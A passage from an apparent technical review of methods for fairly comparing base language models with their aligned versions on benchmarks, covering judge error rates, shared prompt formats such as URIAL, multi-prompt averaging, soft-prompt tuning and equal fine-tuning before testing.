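An untrained small model was worse than string matching, but training it on 80 labelled replies fixed most of its errors. This calls for some caution about the base-model scores of Munjal and colleagues, who used an even smaller extractor and don't report its error rate. But their extractor is a newer model with a simpler task.

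Recent large models seem to be much better judges. Guo and colleagues had Grok 4.6 label which instruction a short piece of generated text was following. Three people labelled 100 of these texts for whether they followed a particular instruction. They were unanimous on 99, and Grok agreed with them on all 99. The true error rate could still be up to about 3%, and texts on which three people agree are probably the easy ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra matched Grok's labels on 98.8% and 97.7% of a larger set. These comparisons did not test whether the models can recognise a correct mathematical answer.

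Even a low error rate can distort the gap if it differs between the two models. Suppose a model's true score is S, and the judge rejects a share m of its right answers and accepts a share w of its wrong ones. The observed score is then

S_obs = S(1 − m) + (1 − S)w

If the judge rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, and both rates are the same for the two models, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − w, so it shrinks a little but keeps its sign. Unequal error rates can reverse the sign. For example, say the base model's true score is 70% and the aligned model's is 68%. If the judge accepts no wrong answers but rejects 8% of the base model's right answers and 2% of the aligned model's, the observed scores are 64.4% and 66.6%. The aligned model then appears 2.2 points better, although it is actually 2 points worse.

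Error rates are quite likely to differ between base and aligned models, because base models' output is messier and often contains several answers. The information given to the judge also matters. Munjal and colleagues didn't show their extractor the question, so that the question couldn't influence it. Luan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and the official answer, which lets a judge recognise equivalent answers but may also lead it to accept a reply that mentions the right answer only in passing.

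The direct remedy is to label a random sample of both models' replies by hand and measure the judge's error rate on each. With 200 replies per model and an error rate of 4%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to check a 10-point gap, but checking Gemma's 1.7-point loss on MMLU would take a couple of thousand replies per model. Reading only the replies on which two scorers disagree takes less work, but it misses errors they share, such as the "C" that both graders rejected.

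## Testing both models with the same prompt

When a tester gives a base model and its aligned version the same prompt, the score gap no longer includes the effect of using different formats, but it still depends on which prompt the tester chose. In the earlier invented example, the aligned model trailed by 7 points when both models got the completion prompt and led by 18 when both got the chat prompt. Common shared prompts each suit one kind of model better, so a result is most convincing when the model the prompt doesn't favor scores higher.

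### A completion prompt or a chat template for both

A few-shot completion prompt measures how well each model continues a document of solved problems. It favours the base model, because an aligned model may answer in its own style and have correct answers marked wrong. İrsoy and colleagues gave plain few-shot prompts to the base and aligned versions of 18 models, and each version did better in nine of the comparisons. The aligned versions' nine wins are fairly good evidence that alignment training helped, because the format put them at a disadvantage. Their nine losses are weaker evidence that the training did harm, because the format could have caused them.

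Testing both models with the chat template measures how well each answers a message placed between role markers, which favours the aligned model. The size of the advantage depends on the base model's pretraining data. One template lowered the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 18 points, and another reduced it to zero. If a base model outscored the aligned model under the template, that would be strong evidence of an alignment tax.

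Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, tested both versions of Qwen2.5 at four sizes, first with plain prompts and then with the chat template. The test used 5,120 items from RewardBench, each with a prompt and two ready-made responses, one marked as better. Li scored each response by its average log-probability per token. The main statistic is the percentage of items on which the response marked as better gets the higher score, which would be 50% by guessing.

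| Size | Base, plain | Aligned, plain | Gap | Base, template | Aligned, template | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.48 | 62.50 | +1.02 | 61.46 | 63.50 | +2.04 |
| 1.5B | 66.52 | 67.15 | +0.63 | 66.82 | 68.34 | +1.52 |
| 3B | 69.28 | 72.32 | +3.04 | 68.89 | 77.17 | +8.28 |
| 7B | 72.62 | 77.05 | +4.43 | 73.24 | 77.83 | +4.59 |

The aligned model scores higher in all eight comparisons. By Wang's rule of thumb, a difference must be about 1.3 points to be significant here, so the two smallest models show no clear gap with plain prompts. The template nearly triples the gap at 3 billion parameters but hardly changes it at 7 billion.

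The base models' scores change by at most 0.6 points, far less than on MATH500. This is probably because the models don't write anything in this test, so a base model can't ramble, leave out the box around its answer or keep writing past the end of it. Most tokens in a response also come well after the template's markers, so the markers have less influence on the average.

Li also measured the margin, the average difference in this score between the better and the worse response. For the aligned 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.350 with plain prompts to 0.689 with the template, while the base model's rose only from 0.201 to 0.218. The gap in margin therefore tripled, from 0.150 to 0.471, although the gap in percentages barely moved. The aligned model made roughly the same number of correct choices with either format.

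Both statistics measure how well a model's probabilities agree with the benchmark's preferences, not whether the model can solve a problem or write the better response. Alignment training often raises the probability of preferred responses directly, so some gain is to be expected. Li also warns that a response can be likely because of its length or a familiar style. The results are good evidence that this particular gap keeps the same sign when the format changes, but they can't settle whether alignment makes Qwen2.5 any less capable.

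### Identifying related models without templates

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, also compared aligned models with and without their templates, but they wanted to find out which models descend from which. Their method sends 600 prompts to a model, turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compresses all the lists into one short vector. A classifier then predicts from two models' vectors whether the models are related, as a base model and its aligned version are.

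Removing the templates raised the classifier's accuracy by 1.1, 2.6 or 1.1 points, depending on which program turned the responses into numbers. Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons between base and aligned models are fairer without templates. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested on only a fifth of their 83 related and 83 random pairs, so one pair changes accuracy by about 3 points. Accuracy also varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

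Even a large gain in matching accuracy would be evidence about how recognizably the models are related rather than how capable they are, because a characteristic wrong answer identifies a model's family as well as a right one does. The classifier was 94.9% accurate when the prompts were lists of random words, which have no correct answer, and 91.9% accurate with ordinary questions. Removing the template presumably makes an aligned model's responses more like those of its base version, which makes the pair easier to match. The aligned model's answers could also get better or worse without affecting the result.

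### A plain question-and-answer layout

A tester can try to avoid both biases by writing "Question:", the question, and then "Answer:" on a new line. This prompt has no role markers or solved examples, and both models' pretraining data included plenty of similar text. It tests what each model does with very little guidance.

The layout favours aligned models if the models have to write their answers. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) that without solved examples, a base model may repeat the question or add background information instead of answering. Aligned models do this much less often. In the tests by Luan and colleagues, adding solved examples to such labels more than doubled the base Llama-3.1-8B's average score.

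Log-likelihood scoring reduces this bias, and may even reverse it if the aligned model tends to open with a full sentence.

### An assistant described in plain text

Lin and colleagues proposed a richer prompt called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), which makes a base model behave like an assistant without further training. The prompt is 1,011 tokens of ordinary text. It starts with a description of a helpful, honest and polite assistant, adapted from the system prompt of Llama 2's chat model. It then has three questions with example answers, followed by the user's request.

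The answers in the examples imitate the style of commercial chatbots. They open with a friendly response to the question, give detailed numbered points, and close with a short summary. One question is about renewable energy, and another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The last asks how best to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to it comforts the user, explains the ethical problem, and suggests something constructive.

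Lin and colleagues expected this to work because of an experiment on next-token choices. They had an aligned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 requests. At every position in the answers, they gave its base version the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the aligned model's next token. That token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the other tokens expressed style or caution, such as "However" or "sorry". The two models agreed more later in an answer.

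This supports the view that alignment mainly changes style, but it doesn't prove it. The base model always continued text that the aligned model had already written, so it never had to start the answer itself. Rare differences can also matter a lot. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and if one of them is "sorry", the whole answer may turn into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues then tested URIAL on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 rated the answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to the harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average of the six ratings.

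| Base model | Base, headings only | Base, URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL removes nearly all of the gap between the base and aligned versions of the smallest model and reverses it for the other two. However, good presentation raises several of the ratings, and URIAL's examples show the model how to present its answers. Llama-2-7B averaged 3.18 with ordinary examples, without the restyled answers or the description, and 4.33 with URIAL. The safety rating alone accounted for about a third of that increase.

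The paper also gives an example of apparent forgetting. Asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL gave the new name, while its aligned version answered that the name hadn't changed. One question is weak evidence, and the prompts also differed, because Lin and colleagues ran each aligned model with its developer's recommended system prompt. Each model in the table was therefore tested with a prompt meant for it.

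### The limits of URIAL

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* In this benchmark, a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 10. The team also had access to the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not released to the public.

| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, aligned | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, aligned |
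|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first answer, URIAL scores higher than the aligned version only in the top two rows, which cover models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. In the other four rows, it scores lower by a point or more. Llama-3-70B is a much stronger base model than Llama-2-70B, but with URIAL their first answers get almost the same rating, while their aligned versions differ by 1.6 points. Either alignment training had become much better by 2024, or URIAL's three examples bring out less of what a strong base model can do.

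The follow-up scores were low partly because each of URIAL's examples contains only one question and one answer. Follow-up scores fell as Zhao and colleagues added more of these examples to the prompt. When they extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. A tester who used only the original prompt would have wrongly attributed part of the low score to missing alignment training.

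Sampling settings also affect the comparison. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and applied a penalty for repetition. With these settings, the base Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. More randomness hurt the base model badly when it had no examples, but hardly affected the aligned model. A high temperature can therefore make the comparison unfair even when both models get the same prompt.

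Giving URIAL to both models would measure how well each can play a given assistant. This would probably favour the base model, because the aligned model already does most of what the prompt teaches, and the prompt might replace its own style with a worse one. On benchmarks with short answers, the friendly openings could also cause errors in a program that looks for a letter or a number.

### Early comparisons

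Researchers were prompting base models to act as assistants before URIAL. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic put 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant before each request and treated the result as a simple baseline for alignment.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared OpenAI's aligned model, InstructGPT, with the base model GPT-3. People preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time when GPT-3 received only the request, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 also received a prefix of examples before it. The prefix removed a good part of InstructGPT's lead, but the two models no longer had the same prompt.

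The exam results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) come closer to using a shared format. For multiple-choice exams, OpenAI used few-shot prompts with worked explanations, apparently for both versions of GPT-4. The base model averaged 73.7% and the aligned model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the later training had not changed the model's capability much. It left free-response questions out of the comparison because its method for those probably favoured a model that follows instructions. All of these models are now several generations old.

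### Averaging over many shared prompts

Instead of choosing one prompt, a tester can give both models a hundred and compare the averages. The obstacle is cost, since 100 prompts on 1,000 questions take 100,000 answers per model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method called PromptEval that estimates all 100 scores from a small share of those answers. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different questions. It works as follows:

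1. Choose which combinations of prompt and question to run, so that every prompt and every question gets about the same number of trials.
2. Run the model on them and record whether each answer is right.
3. Give each prompt i a number θᵢ for how well it works and each question j a number βⱼ for how hard it is. Choose the numbers that make the recorded results most probable.
4. Use these numbers to predict the chance of a right answer for every combination that was left out.
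5. Combine the recorded and predicted results into a score for each prompt, and read off the average, the median or any other quantile.

The prediction in step 4 is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

A prompt with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on a harder one with β = 2. The score in step 5 is a weighted average:

estimated score = λ × (share right among the questions run) + (1 − λ) × (average prediction for the rest)

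where λ is the share of questions run with that prompt.

Suppose the budget is 2,000 answers, the equivalent of two ordinary runs of the benchmark, split evenly among 100 prompts. Each prompt then gets 20 of the 1,000 questions. If the model gets 15 of them right with one prompt and the average prediction for the other 980 is 0.70, the estimate for that prompt is 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.70, or 70.1%. The 20 answers alone would give 75%, with a standard error of about 10 points. Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate quantiles for 100 prompts on MMLU with a budget of this size.

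The formula assumes that a good prompt is good for every question, so it can't represent a prompt that helps with long questions and hurts with short ones. To compare two models, the tester also has to fit the prompt numbers θ separately for each model. Using the same θ for both would assume that every prompt affects both models the same way, which is in doubt.

Averaging makes the gap less dependent on a lucky or unlucky layout, but it doesn't remove the bias of the collection. If a share w of the prompts are chat prompts, the average gap in the invented example is

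−7 + 25w

The models tie when 28% of the prompts use the chat format. At 20%, the base model leads by 2 points, and at 40%, the aligned model leads by 3. A tester who reports an average therefore has to state what share of the prompts used each format, and should preferably report a separate average for each.

The quantiles can be more informative than the average. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user who knows little about prompting would get. An aligned model would probably have its largest lead at the 5% quantile, because a poor prompt can stop a base model from answering at all.

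### The best prompt for each model

A tester can also search the same set of prompts for each model's best one and compare the two best scores:

D* = max S(A, f) − max S(B, f)

where f runs over all the formats in the set. The usual comparison is a crude version of this, with custom taking the place of the search. In the invented example D* is 66 − 62, the same +4 as the usual gap.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how such a search affects a ranking. HELM, a public benchmarking framework, normally gives all models the same fixed prompt. They compared its zero-shot prompt with four alternatives on seven benchmarks. The first alternative only rearranged the prompt, and the second also asked for step-by-step reasoning. For the other two, they searched for good solved examples, and for one of these they also searched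 for better instructions. The table shows average scores over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Best of the five prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | +2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.9 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.2 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 60.4 | +12.6 |

Most of the gain came from asking for reasoning, which raised the average over all models from 61.4% to 66.2%. The two searches added almost nothing more. o3-mini gained least because it already reasons before it answers. HELM gave every model the same prompt, but that prompt lowered the scores of models that reason only when prompted to.

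The best prompts usually brought the models closer together. o3-mini's lead over Claude shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4, and a 13-point lead on a test of medical calculations disappeared. But the gap between the same two models grew from 0.6 points to 4.3 on GPQA. The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks, though some of these changes are well within sampling error.

All six models in the study are aligned, so it provides no direct evidence about base models. If the same pattern holds for them, the model least suited to the shared prompt will gain most from a prompt search. That would be the base model under a shared chat template, and probably the aligned model under a shared completion prompt.

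Searching for the best prompt also favours the model whose scores vary more. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If scores across layouts have a standard deviation of 4 points for the base model and 1 point for the aligned model, picking the best of ten layouts adds about 6 points to the base model's score and 1.5 to the aligned model's. The gain is real if the prompts differ in quality, but if the variation is only sampling error, it will disappear on new questions.

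The remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and report the score on another. Aali and colleagues used two search methods that do this. But their "best" column shows the highest of five scores on the test questions, so it is slightly too high.

### Does a base model try to answer correctly?

Every shared prompt also faces a more basic objection. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, that such tests measure something the models were never trained for. Pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is correct. Similarly, if a program trained to classify tumours did badly at guessing patients' sex, that would not show that it was bad at classifying tumours.

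They think better training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. After "Answer:", a base model might write "C" and then explain why C is a common mistake. A scoring program would record C and mark the model wrong, and the tester couldn't tell whether the model was unable to find the answer or was continuing a different kind of document.

Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on two kinds of argument. One kind is valid: if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner; Ann had lunch; therefore Sam made dinner. The other swaps the last two statements, which makes it invalid, because Sam could have made dinner even if Ann didn't have lunch. A model can complete both by picking the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that came after it. Across 7,600 prompts of each kind, most of the models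 usually wrote the completion that fits this rule, whether or not it was valid.

The experiment shows that a correct conclusion can come from a pattern unrelated to logic, but not that base models' output is generally unaffected by correctness. The prompts end in "Therefore," which makes it unnatural to continue by saying that no conclusion follows. People commit the same fallacy, and a model that reasoned badly would produce the same results. The experiment also had no aligned models for comparison and no solved examples.

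The usual reply is that solved examples make the correct answer the plausible continuation. Suppose, for example, that 80% of the documents that might begin like the prompt contain only correct answers, and the other 20% get half of theirs right. A base model that knows every answer, and continues each kind of document in proportion to its frequency, would be right 90% of the time. Each correct example doubles the odds that the document is one with only correct answers. Four examples would raise those odds from 4:1 to 64:1, and the model would then be right about 99% of the time. If the tester always takes the most probable answer, the model would be right every time even without examples.

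Chan and colleagues accept that examples could work in theory, but object that in practice a model may copy only superficial features, such as the form of the answers or how often each label occurs. They cite earlier work in which examples with random labels did almost as well as examples with correct labels on classification tasks.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check on open-ended requests and found that the content of the examples mattered. They gave two base models URIAL's three examples, then paired each answer with the wrong question. The rating of the first answer fell from 6.99 to 5.04 for Mistral-7B v0.2 and from 6.95 to 5.69 for Llama-3.1-8B. With six mismatched examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.13, close to the minimum of 1. But giving the models only the answers, without any questions, worked nearly as well as the complete examples, with scores of 6.94 for Mistral and 6.83 for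 Llama.

These results support part of each position. The models continued whatever kind of document they were given, even one whose answers don't fit its questions, as the objection predicts. But when the examples were good, the plausible continuation was a good answer, as the reply predicts. MT-Bench rates helpfulness, so the same test on mathematics problems would be more relevant. A direct test of the reply would add solved examples of valid and invalid arguments to the lunch-and-dinner prompts, with "nothing follows" as the answer to the invalid ones, and see whether base models learn to tell them apart.

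The objection also affects low scores more than high ones. A base model may get a problem wrong despite having the ability to solve it, but it is unlikely to get many right by accident when no simple pattern leads to the answers. The base Gemma 3 27B, for example, solved 82.6% of the GSM8K problems with eight examples. A base model's score on such a test is therefore closer to a lower limit on its ability. If the base model beats the aligned one, the objection gives no reason to doubt the result, but if the aligned model wins, part of its lead may only reflect a greater tendency to attempt the question.

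Chan and colleagues consider aligned models a safer subject for reasoning tests, partly because the role markers signal that a successful answer should follow. That argument weakens when a tester removes the template, because an aligned model given a bare completion prompt loses one of its signals to answer correctly. It too may need the solved examples to restore that signal.

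## Tuning both models to the test format before testing

No shared text prompt suits a base model and an aligned model equally well. Researchers can instead give both models the same short training on the test's format before comparing their scores. In experiments so far, this training removes most of the gap between models that had more preparation for a test and those that had less. However, the training in some of these experiments probably teaches the models more than format, which makes the result harder to interpret.

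### Ten trained vectors

A soft prompt is a few extra vectors placed in front of the token vectors of an ordinary prompt. The extra vectors needn't correspond to any words, because training sets their values while the model's own weights stay fixed. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, propose using soft prompts to test language models. Erkan's blog post of the same title, on the website of the German company Aleph Alpha, explains the method, which works as follows:

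1. Put ten trainable vectors, S, in front of the vectors for the prompt's tokens, E(X). The model then receives Z = [S; E(X)].
2. Take a few questions and answers from the benchmark's training split, the part that its creators set aside for training.
3. Adjust the ten vectors slightly so that the model gives the reference answers a higher probability.
4. Repeat this for about 80 steps. These use some 640 examples, or eight per step, and take about a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model.
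5. Put the finished vectors in front of every test question and score the answers.

A model of that size typically uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the soft prompt has 40,960 trainable numbers, or about 0.0006% of the model's parameters.

The post illustrates the problem with a GSM8K question about seashells, whose answer is 16. The benchmark's reference solutions end with "####" and the number. A base model correctly calculates 16, but then repeats the question, answers 8, and keeps going. With the trained vectors, the output is a short calculation that ends in "#### 16".

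The procedure resembles searching for each model's best prompt, by training rather than trial and error. The base and aligned models end up with different vectors, but both get the same number of vectors, training examples and steps. The vectors are learned from the training split, so the tester doesn't use the test questions to choose a prompt.

### Measuring knowledge and format separately

If tuning raises a score, the model may have learned the format or it may have learned to solve more problems. Erkan and colleagues therefore measure the two separately. They use Qwen3-32B as the judge for open-ended tasks.

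| Measure | Multiple-choice tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge accuracy | The most probable option is the right one | The judge finds the right answer anywhere in the response |
| Format-following accuracy | The generated text exactly matches one of the options | The judge finds that the response has the expected form |

During tuning, format-following rose to 90–100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Format-following levelled off after about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks, because the model only has to copy an option with its letter. Open-ended tasks took about 80 steps, since they require answer formats such as hash signs, short phrases or LaTeX, so the team stopped tuning there.

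The flat line is good evidence that the vectors mostly teach format, especially on multiple-choice tasks. It is less convincing on open-ended tasks, because a judge that accepts the right answer anywhere in the response favours a model that keeps writing after its first answer. Suppose a base model gets 50% of the questions right at the first attempt and another 5% only after starting over, so its knowledge accuracy is 55%. If the tuned model stops after one answer and also scores 55%, the line stays flat even though first answers have improved by 5 points.

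### The score gap after soft-prompt tuning

Erkan and colleagues compared prompts without examples, prompts with three solved examples, and soft prompts across seven models and seven datasets. According to Erkan's post, the gap between base and aligned models was smallest with soft prompts, which made the base models' scores comparable to the aligned models'. The post's charts are reconstructions meant to build intuition, so they are not a reliable source of exact figures.

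Aligned models can gain from tuning too, and the size of both gains determines what happens to the gap. If G_B and G_A are the gains of the base and aligned models over their usual tests, the gap after tuning is

D_tuned = D − G_B + G_A

In the earlier invented example, the base model scored 62% and the aligned model 66%, a usual gap of +4. If tuning adds 12 points to the base score and 6 to the aligned one, the gap becomes 4 − 12 + 6 = −2, so the aligned model now trails even though its own score has improved.

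The comparison with few-shot prompts overstates the advantage of soft prompts. Erkan reports that the base models' exact-match scores were near zero on the benchmarks, with or without solved examples. Yet the base Gemma 3 27B scored 82.6% on GSM8K with eight examples in Google DeepMind's test, so the near-zero scores suggest that the scorer was very strict. In the seashell example, a program that stopped the text at "Question:" and took the last number would have found the 16. Soft prompts may still outperform few-shot prompts tested with suitable stop strings and answer extraction, but probably by much less.

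The same weakness affects the team's ranking test. They ranked the base models by score and counted how many swaps of neighbours would turn this order into that of the aligned models. One ranking made without soft prompts was about 11 swaps away. Seven models can be at most 21 swaps apart, so if the ranking covers all seven, Kendall's τ is

τ = 1 − 2 × 11 / 21 ≈ −0.05

This is no better than a random order, because so many scores were near zero that the sorting program often fell back on alphabetical order. Erkan and colleagues found that the ranking of tuned base models predicted the aligned ranking more reliably, which helps developers choose which base model to align. Luan and colleagues' BOSE, which serves the same purpose as tuning but uses text prompts, would be a better baseline than a partly alphabetical ranking.

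### Fine-tuning every model on the same data

An earlier method, from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt's *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), changes all of the model's weights. They start from the observation that developers increasingly prepare base models for the kinds of task in benchmarks. This differs from contamination because the training data need not contain any test questions. Some developers, including those of Qwen and Olmo, add instruction data to pretraining. Others select web pages with benchmarks in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the data.

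Such preparation is hard to detect, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model enough of it that earlier differences no longer matter. They trained each of 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, for three passes over the same data. For multiple choice, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for mathematics, about 600,000 problems with solutions.

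They then compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to mention such practices. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the team separated the two effects with a regression:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the score from random guessing. The constant c is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, and ε is random noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power.

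The table gives the size of θ in percentage points before and after equal fine-tuning. It also compares older base models with copies of them trained on the task data, and newer aligned models with older ones.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older base models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older base models with and without task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
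| Older base models with and without task training | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older aligned models | MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Newer and older aligned models | GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| Newer and older base models | MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Newer and older base models | MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After fine-tuning, the newer base models' advantage on MMLU and GSM8K almost disappeared. The older models gained the most, and many of them had previously scored at the level of random guessing. The 56 models' rankings on MMLU also changed, by 4.8 places on average and by up to 16.

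None of these comparisons pairs an aligned model with its own base version. The closest one compares older base models with copies given task training. That training was known to have caused the gap in scores, and tuning both models before testing removed it. Tuning doesn't remove every difference, because models with more pretraining compute still scored higher afterwards.

On MMLU-Pro and MATH, much of the gap remains after fine-tuning. The team attributes this to training data that didn't fit these tests well. Most of the multiple-choice training questions had four options, whereas MMLU-Pro has ten. When the team removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which is no longer significant.

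Much of the newer models' advantage seems to come from the multiple-choice format. On HellaSwag, newer and older models scored about the same when scoring was based on the probabilities of full answers. On a lettered multiple-choice version of the test, the newer models led by 11.4 points. After equal fine-tuning, the difference was 0.9 points.

### More consistent rankings

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether equal fine-tuning also makes different benchmarks agree about which models are better. The study covered 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and the benchmarks' rankings had an average τ of 0.52 under ordinary testing, according to a post by Zhang (2026). The average rose to 0.76 after each model had trained on a benchmark's own training data, according to Paper Notes' summary of the study. If there are no ties,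 two benchmarks disagree about which of two models is better 24% of the time when τ is 0.52 and 12% of the time when it is 0.76.

Zhang and colleagues report that, within a single model family, benchmark rankings that had strongly disagreed agreed almost perfectly after equal fine-tuning, and they recommend making this fine-tuning a standard part of benchmarking. This would help predict which model will be best after a company has trained it for its own purposes. But agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that the adjusted scores are more accurate. If alignment really improved a model's mathematics and weakened its knowledge of history, the rankings on those two subjects should disagree, and a method that made them agree would hide a real difference.

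### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared base models directly with models made from them by further training. Their method doesn't need a training split. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the basic format.
2. The model answers the test questions many times without seeing the official answers. The most common answer to each question counts as correct, and reinforcement learning makes that answer more probable.

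In published results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, models fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After every model had gone through both stages, this lead almost disappeared, except for the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, which kept a consistent advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task, while learning from a stronger model can improve reasoning itself.

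The starting figure of 27 points is probably too high. Wang and Heckel took the base model's score from Liu and colleagues, whose results show that much of such a lead disappears when the base model gets only the question.

Rewarding the majority answer can improve accuracy as well as teach a format. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 21, in five of eight attempts at the problem about the baker's rolls, and 24 in the other three. Rewarding the majority answer can raise its success rate on that question from 63% to nearly 100%, even if every attempt was already readable. Models that have already been through reinforcement learning tend to give more consistent answers, so they have less to gain from this. The base model may therefore have caught up partly because it received much the same kind of training as those models.

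Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and found almost the same accuracy on the other half, so the gains don't come from memorising particular questions.

### Does tuning teach the task as well as the format?

The seashell example suggests that tuning ten vectors can change more than a solution's closing line. The tuned model's solution contains calculator notes in double angle brackets, a format it learned from GSM8K's reference solutions. Learning to set out work this way may also improve a weak model's reasoning.

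Soft prompts can raise scores a lot. *Learning How to Ask* (2021) used them to draw facts out of older language models, and training the prompts raised one BERT model's score from below 1% with random vectors to 48.1%. Much of the gain presumably came from knowledge that the random vectors had failed to bring out. But if most of the training answers to one type of question were "French", vectors that favoured "French" would also raise the score.

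The small number of vectors is a weak safeguard. At 16 bits per number, ten vectors hold about 80 kilobytes, roughly 40 times the information in URIAL's 1,011-token prompt. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found that soft prompts consistently beat solved examples on its three tasks, and that their length was not significantly related to the final score. The limit on training steps probably matters more. The best reply to the objection is therefore Erkan and colleagues' finding that knowledge accuracy stayed flat, since it comes from a direct test of what the model might have learned from the vectors.

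That defence doesn't apply to equal fine-tuning, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't claim it does, because they set out to equalise preparation for the whole task. Three passes over 100,000 questions amount to more than 400 times as many examples as the soft prompts saw. If alignment had taught a model some mathematics, 600,000 practice problems could teach its base version the same thing. The two models would then score equally even though alignment had added a real ability.

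A tester can separate the effect of learning the format from that of learning the subject by tuning the models on a different subject in the same format. The HellaSwag result comes close to such a test. According to Wang and Heckel, the training questions were mostly reading comprehension. They can't have taught the models much about the everyday events in HellaSwag, so the gap more likely closed because the models had practice in choosing a letter. Soft prompts could be tested in a similar way, by training the vectors on one subject and measuring the gap on another.

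### Is the tuned model still the one the developer released?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the tester ends up comparing two new models. This matters most for the aligned model, because fine-tuning may undo part of its alignment. If the aligned model scores lower than its base version before fine-tuning and matches it afterwards, the loss was recoverable, but people who use the released model still experience it. A loss that remains after both models get the same fine-tuning is better evidence that the aligned model lacks some ability.

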